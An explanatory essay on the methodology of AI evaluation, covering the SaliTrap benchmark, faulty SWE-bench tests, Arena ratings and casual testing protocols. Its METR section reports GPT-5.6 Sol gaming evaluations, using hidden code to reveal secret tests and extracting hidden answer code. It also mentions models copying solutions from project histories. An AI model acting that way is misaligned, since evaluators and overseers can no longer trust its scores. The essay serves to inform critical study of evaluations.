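If a model can solve a hard problem, it is also less safe to assume that it can solve an easy one than it would be with a person. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that exam questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, but that the match varies widely between subjects and tests.

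In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on unfamiliar puzzle games when run with the more helpful of two harnesses. But on 13 September, an X user called Husk posted a video of ChatGPT struggling to spell "seventeen". The Poke's *This hilarious video of ChatGPT’s struggle to spell ‘Seventeen’* (2026) collected the jokes that followed and suggested that the AI apocalypse might take a while.

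The model that failed at spelling may not be the one that succeeded at the games. The Poke identifies the system in Husk's video only as ChatGPT, which offers several models and settings. The video may show a much smaller model than Astra, or one that had no time to think.

The evidence of uneven ability is better where the model's name is known. GPT-5.2 recommended walking in all ten of Opper's February runs, yet it solved 42% of CAR-bench's ambiguous in-car tasks on all three attempts at each. The two tests may have used different settings, but the CAR-bench tasks, which look harder to a person, were clearly not harder for GPT-5.2.

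Sometimes a model that does one thing well fails at another because of limits on what it can perceive. In the summer of 2026, Karpathy had Claude Opus 5 turn a paragraph of *The Lord of the Rings* into an animated 3D scene. According to The Decoder, the model wrote 5,500 lines of code in about two hours, for roughly ten dollars. But it couldn't watch the video and had to check its work from screenshots, so it made mistakes that a person watching the scene might have noticed. Spelling can be difficult for a similar reason, since a language model receives "seventeen" as one or more tokens rather than as nine separate letters.

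## How a systematic evaluation is built, and where it also fails

In July 2026 a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance turned the car wash question into a benchmark called SaliTrap, described in their paper *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. The benchmark's *construct*, the thing it is meant to measure, is *salience bias*. This is a tendency to work with the details a request states, such as a distance of 50 metres, and overlook an unstated condition that the task depends on.

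### From one question to 1,145

The researchers first set rules for the test items. Each item must involve a plan that common knowledge rules out, with enough numbers to look like an ordinary planning question. It also can't contain a separate, sensible task that a model could complete while ignoring the flaw in the plan.

The car wash question breaks the first rule, because the user can get the car washed by driving there. In SaliTrap, the only right answer is that the plan won't work. The benchmark therefore measures something slightly different from the question that inspired it.

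| Type of trap | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | Carrying sand in a funnel with an open outlet |
| Environmental mismatch | 164 | Navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field |
| Temporal or physiological violation | 301 | Studying the day after tomorrow to raise the score of a past exam |
| Rule mismatch | 485 | Paying at a supermarket with an amusement park's game tokens |

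The items are much longer than the car wash question and contain six distracting numbers on average. The funnel item, originally in Chinese, gives the distance to the sandpit, the size of the funnel, the worker's walking pace and the price per trip. The question is how many trips the job needs and what they will cost.

Experts wrote the first examples of each type. Claude Opus 4.7 produced more in small batches, and a program discarded any that were too similar to earlier ones. Language models then checked whether each candidate's plan was still impossible, whether it would still be impossible without the numbers, and whether the request sounded like something a person would ask.

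Next, one of four strong models answered the candidate question, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the answer. A candidate qualified if the model fell for the trap, the wording was natural enough, and the same kind of failure occurred in most of five repeats. If the model spotted the trap immediately, the pipeline rewrote the question to hide the trap better and tried again. The researchers kept up to five versions of each original idea.

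### What counts as a pass

The judge gives every answer one of five labels. In a *strict pass*, the model identifies the problem early and declines to make the plan. In *sycophantic compliance*, it identifies the problem early but makes the plan anyway. In a *CoT hijacked* answer (CoT means chain of thought), it starts on the calculations and notices the problem only later. In a *hard fail*, it never mentions the problem. In a *refusal*, it declines without showing that it understood why.

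The main score is the share of strict passes, which the researchers call the trap avoidance rate. Of the 12 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 44.5% and GPT-5.4 at 41.2%. The other eight scored below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. The two highest-scoring models date from April 2026, so newer ones may do better.

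This is a strict standard. A model that works out the number of trips fails even if it then warns the user that the sand will run out of the funnel.

The paper is less clear about how often users got no warning. It gives a hard-fail rate of 31.1% for Opus 4.7, but its other figures imply that about 12% of the answers were hijacked. If these were separate groups, the percentages for all the labels would add up to 111%, so the hard-fail figure probably includes the hijacked answers. In that case, about 19% of Opus 4.7's answers contained no warning.

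The researchers also found that models often noticed a trap without avoiding it. They report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap, but this figure excludes strict passes, in which the model recognised the trap and acted accordingly. With those included, GLM-5.1 noticed the trap in about 78% of its answers, and in 56% of those it noticed early but complied anyway, which is still a high rate.

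### Numbers, hints and better prompts

Items with more numbers had lower avoidance rates and more hijacked answers. The trend appeared within all four types of trap, so differences between the types can't fully explain it. But the researchers compared different items, and those with more numbers may also have been longer or more complicated. A better test would add or remove numbers in the same item and ask the model again.

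The paper also models the effect mathematically. In the model, each added number multiplies the odds of avoiding the trap by e^(−λ), where λ is how distracting that number is. If λ is 0.1, for example, each such number lowers the odds by about 10%. The model assumes that λ is never negative, so the decline follows from that assumption and isn't further evidence of the effect.

To find out whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, the researchers retested four of them on the questions where they had shown sycophantic compliance. They asked each question again with a hint that the plan might be impossible, then with a statement that it definitely contained a trap. In a third version, they left out the task and asked only about the underlying fact, such as whether a funnel can hold sand. The table gives the share of these failures that became strict passes. The last column, calculated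 from the paper's main results, gives the share of each model's failures that the experiment covered.

| Model | Hint | Told of a trap | Fact alone | Failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 21% |

The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. The experiment supports this for the cases it covers, which isn't surprising, because the models had already noticed the trap in those cases. It doesn't cover the hard fails, where missing knowledge is more plausible. The question about the fact alone is also rather easy. It presents the true statement, so a model inclined to agree would start with the right answer.

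Finally, the researchers tested three instructions on two models, using the full benchmark. The most successful was to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions made the task possible, and to stop if they didn't. It raised GLM-5.1's avoidance rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. Making the models write a verdict of "feasible" or "infeasible" before continuing helped less, raising the rates to 43.8% and 32.1%. The researchers suggest that the models sometimes wrote the verdict as a formality and then ignored it.

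With the best instruction, GLM-5.1 missed the problem completely (a hard fail) in only 0.4% of its answers. But more than 40% of its answers weren't strict passes, so it often mentioned the problem too late or made the plan anyway.

The instruction that produced these gains may also cause false alarms, which SaliTrap can't measure because every item contains an impossible plan. Even a model that objected to every request would never raise a false alarm on this test. A developer who wants to add the instruction to a product would also need to know how often it makes the model object to workable plans, such as carrying sand in a bucket.

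### Questions that models had to fail

SaliTrap's main limit comes from how its pipeline selected questions. It kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote those the model had answered well. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, as the researchers point out.

Suppose a model makes this kind of mistake on 2% of 10,000 ordinary requests. On a benchmark made up of those 200 failures, it would score near zero, despite handling the other 9,800 requests correctly. SaliTrap's selection was less extreme because it used four models and didn't require any of them to fail every item. Still, a score of 54.8% doesn't show that Opus 4.7 misses the obvious in nearly half of everyday requests.

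Item selection can also affect the ranking. Items were chosen based on failures by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also among the 12 models in the final test. This probably made the benchmark harder for them than for the other eight. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still came first and second, but the effect could matter for models with similar scores. Opus 4.7 might also have had an advantage, because it wrote and rewrote many of the questions.

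All 12 models failed the same 207 items. The models may share a weakness, or some of the items may be faulty. A person would have to read the items to find out.

### What a sound evaluation adds

SaliTrap is much better than asking one question and judging the answer by eye, but it omits several steps that would make its results easier to interpret.

| Step | Problem it helps to prevent | SaliTrap |
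|---|---|---|
| Stated claim | Deciding what a result means after seeing it | Yes, with rules for what counts as an item |
| Sampled items | Generalising from unusual questions | No, it selects items that a model failed |
| Several wordings | Relying on one phrase | Partly, with up to five versions of each idea |
| Repeated runs | Mistaking chance for a stable difference | Five when selecting items, but no repeats reported for the main scores |
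| Declared elicitation | Blaming the model for an unhelpful set-up | Yes, a single message with no system prompt |
| Checked scorer | Marking right answers wrong, or wrong ones right | No comparison with human graders reported |
| Human baseline | Misjudging how hard the test is | None reported |
| Error bars | Treating a small gap as meaningful | None with the main scores |

The human baseline would be especially useful here. In the Rapidata poll, more than a quarter of people chose "walk" for the original car wash question, and some people would surely start calculating when they read the funnel item.

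In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on automated benchmarks for public comment. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the US, published it in July as guidance for independent evaluators. The guidance lists tools including Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, which comes with many public benchmarks.

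Before testing a model, evaluators should write down why they are testing it and exactly what they want to measure, according to the July guidance. "Can it reason?" is too vague. The guidance's example, the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, is specific enough to limit what anyone can claim from the score.

It also separates how evaluators prompt models from how they score them. They should score every model by the same criteria, but they can adapt the prompts if they want each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. They should record each prompt change and its effect. A test meant to predict how a model will do in a product should resemble the way people use that product.

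The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret the results. NIST addresses part of that problem in a separate publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The publication distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its average over the larger set of possible questions that Miller describes. Generalized accuracy needs wider error bars, so two models can differ clearly on a benchmark without differing clearly on the larger set.

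For SaliTrap, that larger set would be all the questions its pipeline might have produced, not the requests people make every day. If the 1,145 items were independent, Opus 4.7's score of 54.8% would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 percentage points either way. But the items include up to five versions of each idea, so there may be as few as 229 ideas. If a model either passed or failed every version of an idea, the margin could reach 6.4 points. The top two models would probably still be in the same order, but the one-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 is too small to rank them.

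Averages can also hide differences in reliability. NIST describes two sets of questions, one about tables of penguin data and one about logical fallacies, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. When asked the same question repeatedly, the models were more consistent on the tables than on the fallacies. Someone who asked each question only once would get similar scores on the two sets and miss this difference.

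### Errors in the scoring

More questions and runs don't help if the scoring is wrong. Jo's first scorer for the car wash experiment gave every condition a pass rate of 0%. The new scorer had a better list of phrases, but Claude often put the word "walk" in bold, and Jo had to remove the asterisks that produce bold text before the scorer could recognise "should walk". If an answer contained phrases for both options, the scorer counted it as ambiguous unless one kind outnumbered the other by two to one.

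A score of 0% everywhere at least looks suspicious. An error that affects only some answers is harder to notice. If a model's true pass rate is p, and the scorer rejects a share a of the right answers and accepts a share b of the wrong ones, the measured rate is

measured rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Suppose one model is right 80% of the time but uses a format that makes the scorer reject 30% of its right answers. Another is right 70% of the time, and the scorer rejects only 5% of its right answers. If the scorer never accepts a wrong answer, the measured rates are 56% and 66.5%, so the less accurate model appears better. Running the test many more times would make this false ranking look more certain.

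The July guidance therefore recommends comparing an automatic scorer with human judgements on a representative sample of answers. It also warns that deciding to automate scoring can change what evaluators measure, because they may choose abilities that a machine can score easily over the ones they care about.

### Whether a benchmark measures what it claims

A test has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores support claims about what it is meant to measure (the construct). In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded how each benchmark's construct was defined, its items chosen, its answers scored and its conclusions justified.

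Nearly all the papers had a weakness in at least one of these areas. About 78% defined the concept they were measuring, but in almost half of those papers, the concept is one that experts disagree about or that has no clear definition. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

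Many benchmarks also used whatever questions were easily available. For 12.3% these were the only items, and another 27.0% relied on them in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

A score can also depend on skills other than the one being tested. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. The reviewers consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics but are more cautious about using it to test logical reasoning. Models also did much worse on a newer set of similar problems, which suggests that some had learned from the original ones.

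SaliTrap has a similar difficulty. Its name implies that models fail because the numbers distract them, but they might also go along with a strange plan because they treat the question as an exercise. The funnel item tells the model to "Ignore the weight of the funnel itself", which sounds like a textbook problem. People who solve such problems learn not to object to unrealistic situations. Asking the models about the same plan in a short, ordinary message would help separate these explanations.

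The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at one of these conferences. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but 16.0% is low enough that this hardly affects the conclusion about statistics.

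### Correct code that fails the tests

A benchmark can pass a careful review and still contain many faulty items. SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of how well models write software. It gives a model the code of an open-source project and a description of a real problem in it, then runs tests on the model's solution. The solution has to pass all of these tests, which the model can't see.

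OpenAI created this version in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had too many unfair tests and vague descriptions. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The report says that at least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description.

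The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of solving the problem. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a model could fix the problem correctly and still fail because it had chosen another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't include. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests checked fixes for three bugs. In both kinds of fault, the request is underspecified and the scorer accepts only one reading of it.

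The figure of 59.4% applies only to a set of problems that OpenAI chose because its model had found them difficult. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. The benchmark therefore had little room left to distinguish between the strongest models.

Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter in a later version.

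To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark. For some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, though it doesn't show how many points each gained from it.

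OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks were also broken. An automated review supervised by researchers found faults in 200 tasks, and human engineers found them in 249. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others checked too little, so they accepted incomplete solutions.

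The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that were too easy may explain some of these passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

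Keeping the questions secret can reduce contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started an evaluation programme, AITE, that tests models on data they can't have seen. But outsiders can't inspect secret questions for the kinds of mistakes that OpenAI found.

### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators can also get very different results from the same set of runs. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's *time horizon*. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

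In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol used hidden code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

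| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense if the aim is to test whether the model can do the work as intended, but it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a high score by any means, which could be relevant to security but is a different ability from writing the software.

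Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. The full set that METR (2026) described in January has 228 tasks, and only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer. Losing several of those makes the estimate extremely uncertain. The interval extends up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

The choice also changes how Sol compares with other models. An 11.3-hour estimate puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A 270-hour estimate would put it far above both.

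METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test results OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust independent oversight.

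## What casual tests are good for, and how to run a better one

A casual test can prove that something is possible, since one genuine success is enough. It can also expose a fault that nobody was looking for, as the car wash question did.

Casual tests are also a sensible way to choose a system for one's own work. A translator might try two chatbots on ten paragraphs from last week. That is a very small sample, but it comes from the work the translator actually does, while a benchmark with far more questions may have none that resemble it.

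### Vibe-testing

For *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues surveyed 51 people about how they judge AI models. Most (82%) had informally tested models with their own prompts or tasks, a practice known as *vibe-testing*, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Their most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing answers side by side. In judging answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted the way they work.

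The respondents were volunteers from sites such as X and Reddit. Only 6% were non-technical and 92% used AI tools every day, so the percentages are a poor guide to the general public.

The team also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Each had to name a model, describe at least one thing the tester had tried, and include a subjective judgement. Two language models picked out the individual tests, and the researchers checked the results by hand. (They had chosen those two models by vibe-testing.)

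Itzhak and colleagues define vibe-testing as people adapting what they ask and how they judge the answers. For example, they vary the task's difficulty, how much background they supply and how much they leave unsaid. They may judge an answer by its tone, how tiring it is to read or whether it sounds human. Two people can therefore test the same pair of models, prefer different ones, and each be right about which to use.

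To find out how much this matters, the researchers automated the process. They invented four users, ranging from a beginner who wants clear explanations to an advanced developer who wants concise code. A language model rewrote short Python problems to suit each user, and other language models acted as judges, comparing two systems' answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer passed the problem's tests, it won. Otherwise the judges' preferences decided the result, weighted by what the user cared about.

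The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won on one of the two sets of problems.

| Opponent and prompts | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, personalised | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, original | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, personalised | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |

With the original prompts, the beginner would have chosen GPT-OSS-20B over the much larger GPT-5.1, but prompts written for a beginner reversed that preference. Neutral rewordings changed little, so sensitivity to wording alone doesn't explain the reversal. Itzhak and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers focused on the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote like a tutor. GPT-5.1 could probably explain things well too, but the original prompts didn't include a request for explanation.

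But personalisation made little difference for the beginner in a comparison of two Qwen3 models of different sizes.

The judges are the main weakness of the experiment. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were two of the three judges in the comparison between them, so they were assessing their own answers. GPT-5.1 also wrote the personalised prompts on which it did better, although the trends were mostly similar when a Qwen model wrote them. Six graduate students checked 32 of the comparisons. They agreed with the model judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but agreement was low on the personalised prompts, which only eight of the 32 used. The evidence that people's criteria affect the result is therefore stronger than the evidence that their prompts do.

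### Judges fill gaps too

GPT-5.1 won 3% of its comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer. The original prompts were the same for both users, so the difference came from the judging. If a request doesn't specify what a good answer would be, the judge has to interpret it, just as the model did.

Malaviya and colleagues found this effect in 2024. When neither the answering models nor the model judges had any background about the user, the judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. When only the judges had the background, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%.

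Human judges were steadier, still preferring Gemini by 51% to 41% when only they had the background and switching to GPT-4o only when the models had it too. They judged only 100 questions per pair of models, so small shifts could be due to chance. With background, both kinds of judges also relied less on surface features such as style and length to explain their choices.

A judge's standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They used only models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For 14 pairs of models that people judged often in both years, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher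 from their first recorded vote.

Yet in 2024 the stronger model in a pair kept winning about the same share of the votes that chose a winner. Chen and colleagues conclude that better models had raised people's expectations. Harder prompts could also explain part of the rise, but this is difficult to check because the data contain only labels for features such as complexity, not the prompts themselves. Either way, someone who thinks a chatbot has got worse can check by comparing its new answers with saved old ones instead of relying on memory.

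### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, pools a huge number of casual tests. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Arena then reveals the models' names.

Counting wins would be unfair to models that faced strong opponents, so Arena fits a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each AI model a rating R based on whom it beat. Arena puts the ratings in the range of chess ratings, as LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* explains. On the chess scale, leaving ties aside,

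P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A leads by 100 points, voters would prefer it about 64% of the time. The gaps at the top are much smaller. ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the standings for 5 to 11 October, lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 1525 points, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1507 and GPT-5.5 29th with 1477. By the formula, voters would prefer the first model to the second 53% of the time and to the 29th 57% of the time. Someone who compared the first and 29th models on one prompt would often prefer the lower-ranked one.

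Some places in the ranking are also meaningless because the ratings are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's rating has a margin of error of 8 points either way, so its three-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is not a clear difference.

Arena's ratings measure which answers people prefer for the prompts they happen to type. Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty from affecting the votes, and the large number of votes averages out much of the luck. But voters often can't check whether an answer is true. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) cites research finding that such rankings reward answers that seem helpful and are a weaker test of accuracy and honesty. Arena has since added a factuality measure that extracts and checks claims, according to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), a report from Iran's Mehr News.

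An average over all voters may also be wrong for a particular person. If beginners and experts want different answers, as in the vibe-testing experiment, the ranking depends on how many of each visit the site.

### The dispute over the leaderboard

Arena let developers test several private versions of a model and publish only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and argued that the practice favoured a few large companies and inflated their ratings.

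Choosing the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because every score includes some luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlapped, so the gap was within the expected noise. This is true, but a developer who can choose to publish the higher score still benefits from the noise. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly as in that experiment, the highest score among ten identical entries will be about 15 points too high on average.

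The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. The paper gives two figures for its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these gains depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Even so, an extra 11 points would lift the model in ninth place to third in the October standings.

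Singh and colleagues also argued that companies with more Arena data can train their models for the kind of prompts Arena uses. In their experiment, adding such data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and a language model as its judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. But Meta acknowledged that it had entered a version of Llama 4 optimised for Arena, and the ordinary version did much worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

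Both sides have a commercial interest. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Arena sells evaluation services to the AI companies it ranks, according to a funding announcement (LMArena, 2026). Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in its latest funding round, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*.

Arena has changed some of its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (Arena, 30 April 2026) says that a privately tested model's score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. If a model appears on the leaderboard before its release, its developer must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

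But developers can still test several versions privately and withdraw them without publishing the scores. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. The preliminary label reduces the benefit of a lucky score, since the final rating needs new votes, but it doesn't stop developers from using private tests to find the version Arena's voters like best.

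### A bet with rules fixed in advance

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI image models would learn to combine objects as described in the prompt. Models at the time often included the right objects but combined them incorrectly. For example, when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they put the lipstick on the astronaut.

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the terms of his bet with Vitor. In June 2025, the best available model would draw each of five scenes ten times. Alexander would win if, for at least three scenes, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement between them.

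| Date | Model | Scenes judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best then available | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 according to Alexander, 1 of 5 according to Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. His readers objected, and Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had its staff score the images. They accepted only the image of the cat in a top hat. One complaint was that a basketball looked more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited.

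The bet's terms fixed the prompts, the number of images and the pass mark, but not how red a red basketball had to be. One prompt, "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", could put the hat on either the man or the cat. Edwin Chen reports in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that Surge's judges decided it belonged on the cat. Imagen 3 also received different scores, three out of five from Alexander and four from a LessWrong user in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*.

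In June 2025, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. This was much better than the terms required. A model that got each scene right in 7% of its images would still have won about half the time, because one correct image in ten was enough.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus accepts that Alexander has a strong case for winning the bet, but disputes the suggestion that AI has mastered this kind of composition in general. Five scenes are too few to establish that, and they had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Alexander himself reports that GPT-4o failed a harder prompt, which asked for a fox holding a basketball and reading a newspaper, with a raven on the fox's shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.

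Newer models can draw some scenes of that kind. In April, Willison (2026) shared a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle, but this is a single chosen example.

The bet settled whether a model could meet Vitor's challenge by the agreed date. The public terms kept Alexander from lowering the standard in 2022 and Vitor from raising it in 2025.

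### A protocol for an ordinary user

Someone with a free afternoon can run a much better test than asking a single question. Suppose they want to know which of two chatbots better answers questions like the one about the car wash.

Before asking the chatbots anything, the tester writes down a specific claim, such as "Chatbot A is more likely than chatbot B to notice whether a short errand needs the car." The tester also writes down what result would support the claim, such as a lead of at least eight right answers out of 32.

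Next, the tester needs several errands, all 100 metres from home, for which the chatbot has to recommend walking or driving. The obvious answer should be right for some of them.

| Errand | Sensible choice |
|---|---|
| Wash the car | Drive |
| Fill the car's tank | Drive |
| Have a mechanic listen to the engine | Drive |
| Hand the car over to a buyer at the garage | Drive |
| Buy a gift card at the car wash | Walk |
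| Buy milk at the petrol station | Walk |
| Pay last month's bill at the garage | Walk |
| Collect the car after a repair | Walk |

A chatbot that always recommends walking, or always recommends driving, will get half of these errand questions right. Someone choosing a chatbot for work should replace the errands with recent requests of their own.

The tester then lists the acceptable readings of each request. The mechanic might be willing to walk over to the car, so an answer that suggests asking the mechanic first could be reasonable. A chatbot might also ask where the car is. The tester can count that as right, wrong or neither, but has to decide before seeing the answers. Giving the questions to a friend is an easy way to find readings the tester has missed.

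Each errand should have two wordings that don't change the right answer. Asking each version twice gives 32 answers per chatbot.

The tester asks each question in a new chat. Memory and personal instructions should be off if the claim is about the chatbot in general. If the tester only wants to know which product suits them, it makes sense to leave both on. The tester saves each full reply and records the date, product, model name and thinking setting, and whether web search was on. Testing both chatbots on the same day makes it less likely that an update will affect only one.

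Before scoring, a friend can put all 64 replies in random order and remove the chatbots' names. The tester marks each reply as "drive", "walk" or "unclear" before finding out which chatbot wrote it. For a task with no single right answer, such as writing a letter, the tester can compare the replies in pairs, using criteria chosen in advance. Anyone who plans to repeat the test in six months should keep the old replies and score them again, mixed with the new ones, because the tester's standards may have risen by then.

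Suppose chatbot A gets 29 right and chatbot B gets 20, and all of B's mistakes are on errands that need the car. The tester can conclude that A did better on these eight errands with the recorded settings, and that B often recommended walking when the errand needed the car. A would probably do better on similar errands too, but this is less certain because the 32 answers cover only eight situations. The test can't show which chatbot is better at planning a holiday, or whether B would catch up with more thinking time. If the scores were 29 and 27, the tester should report that the test found no clear difference.
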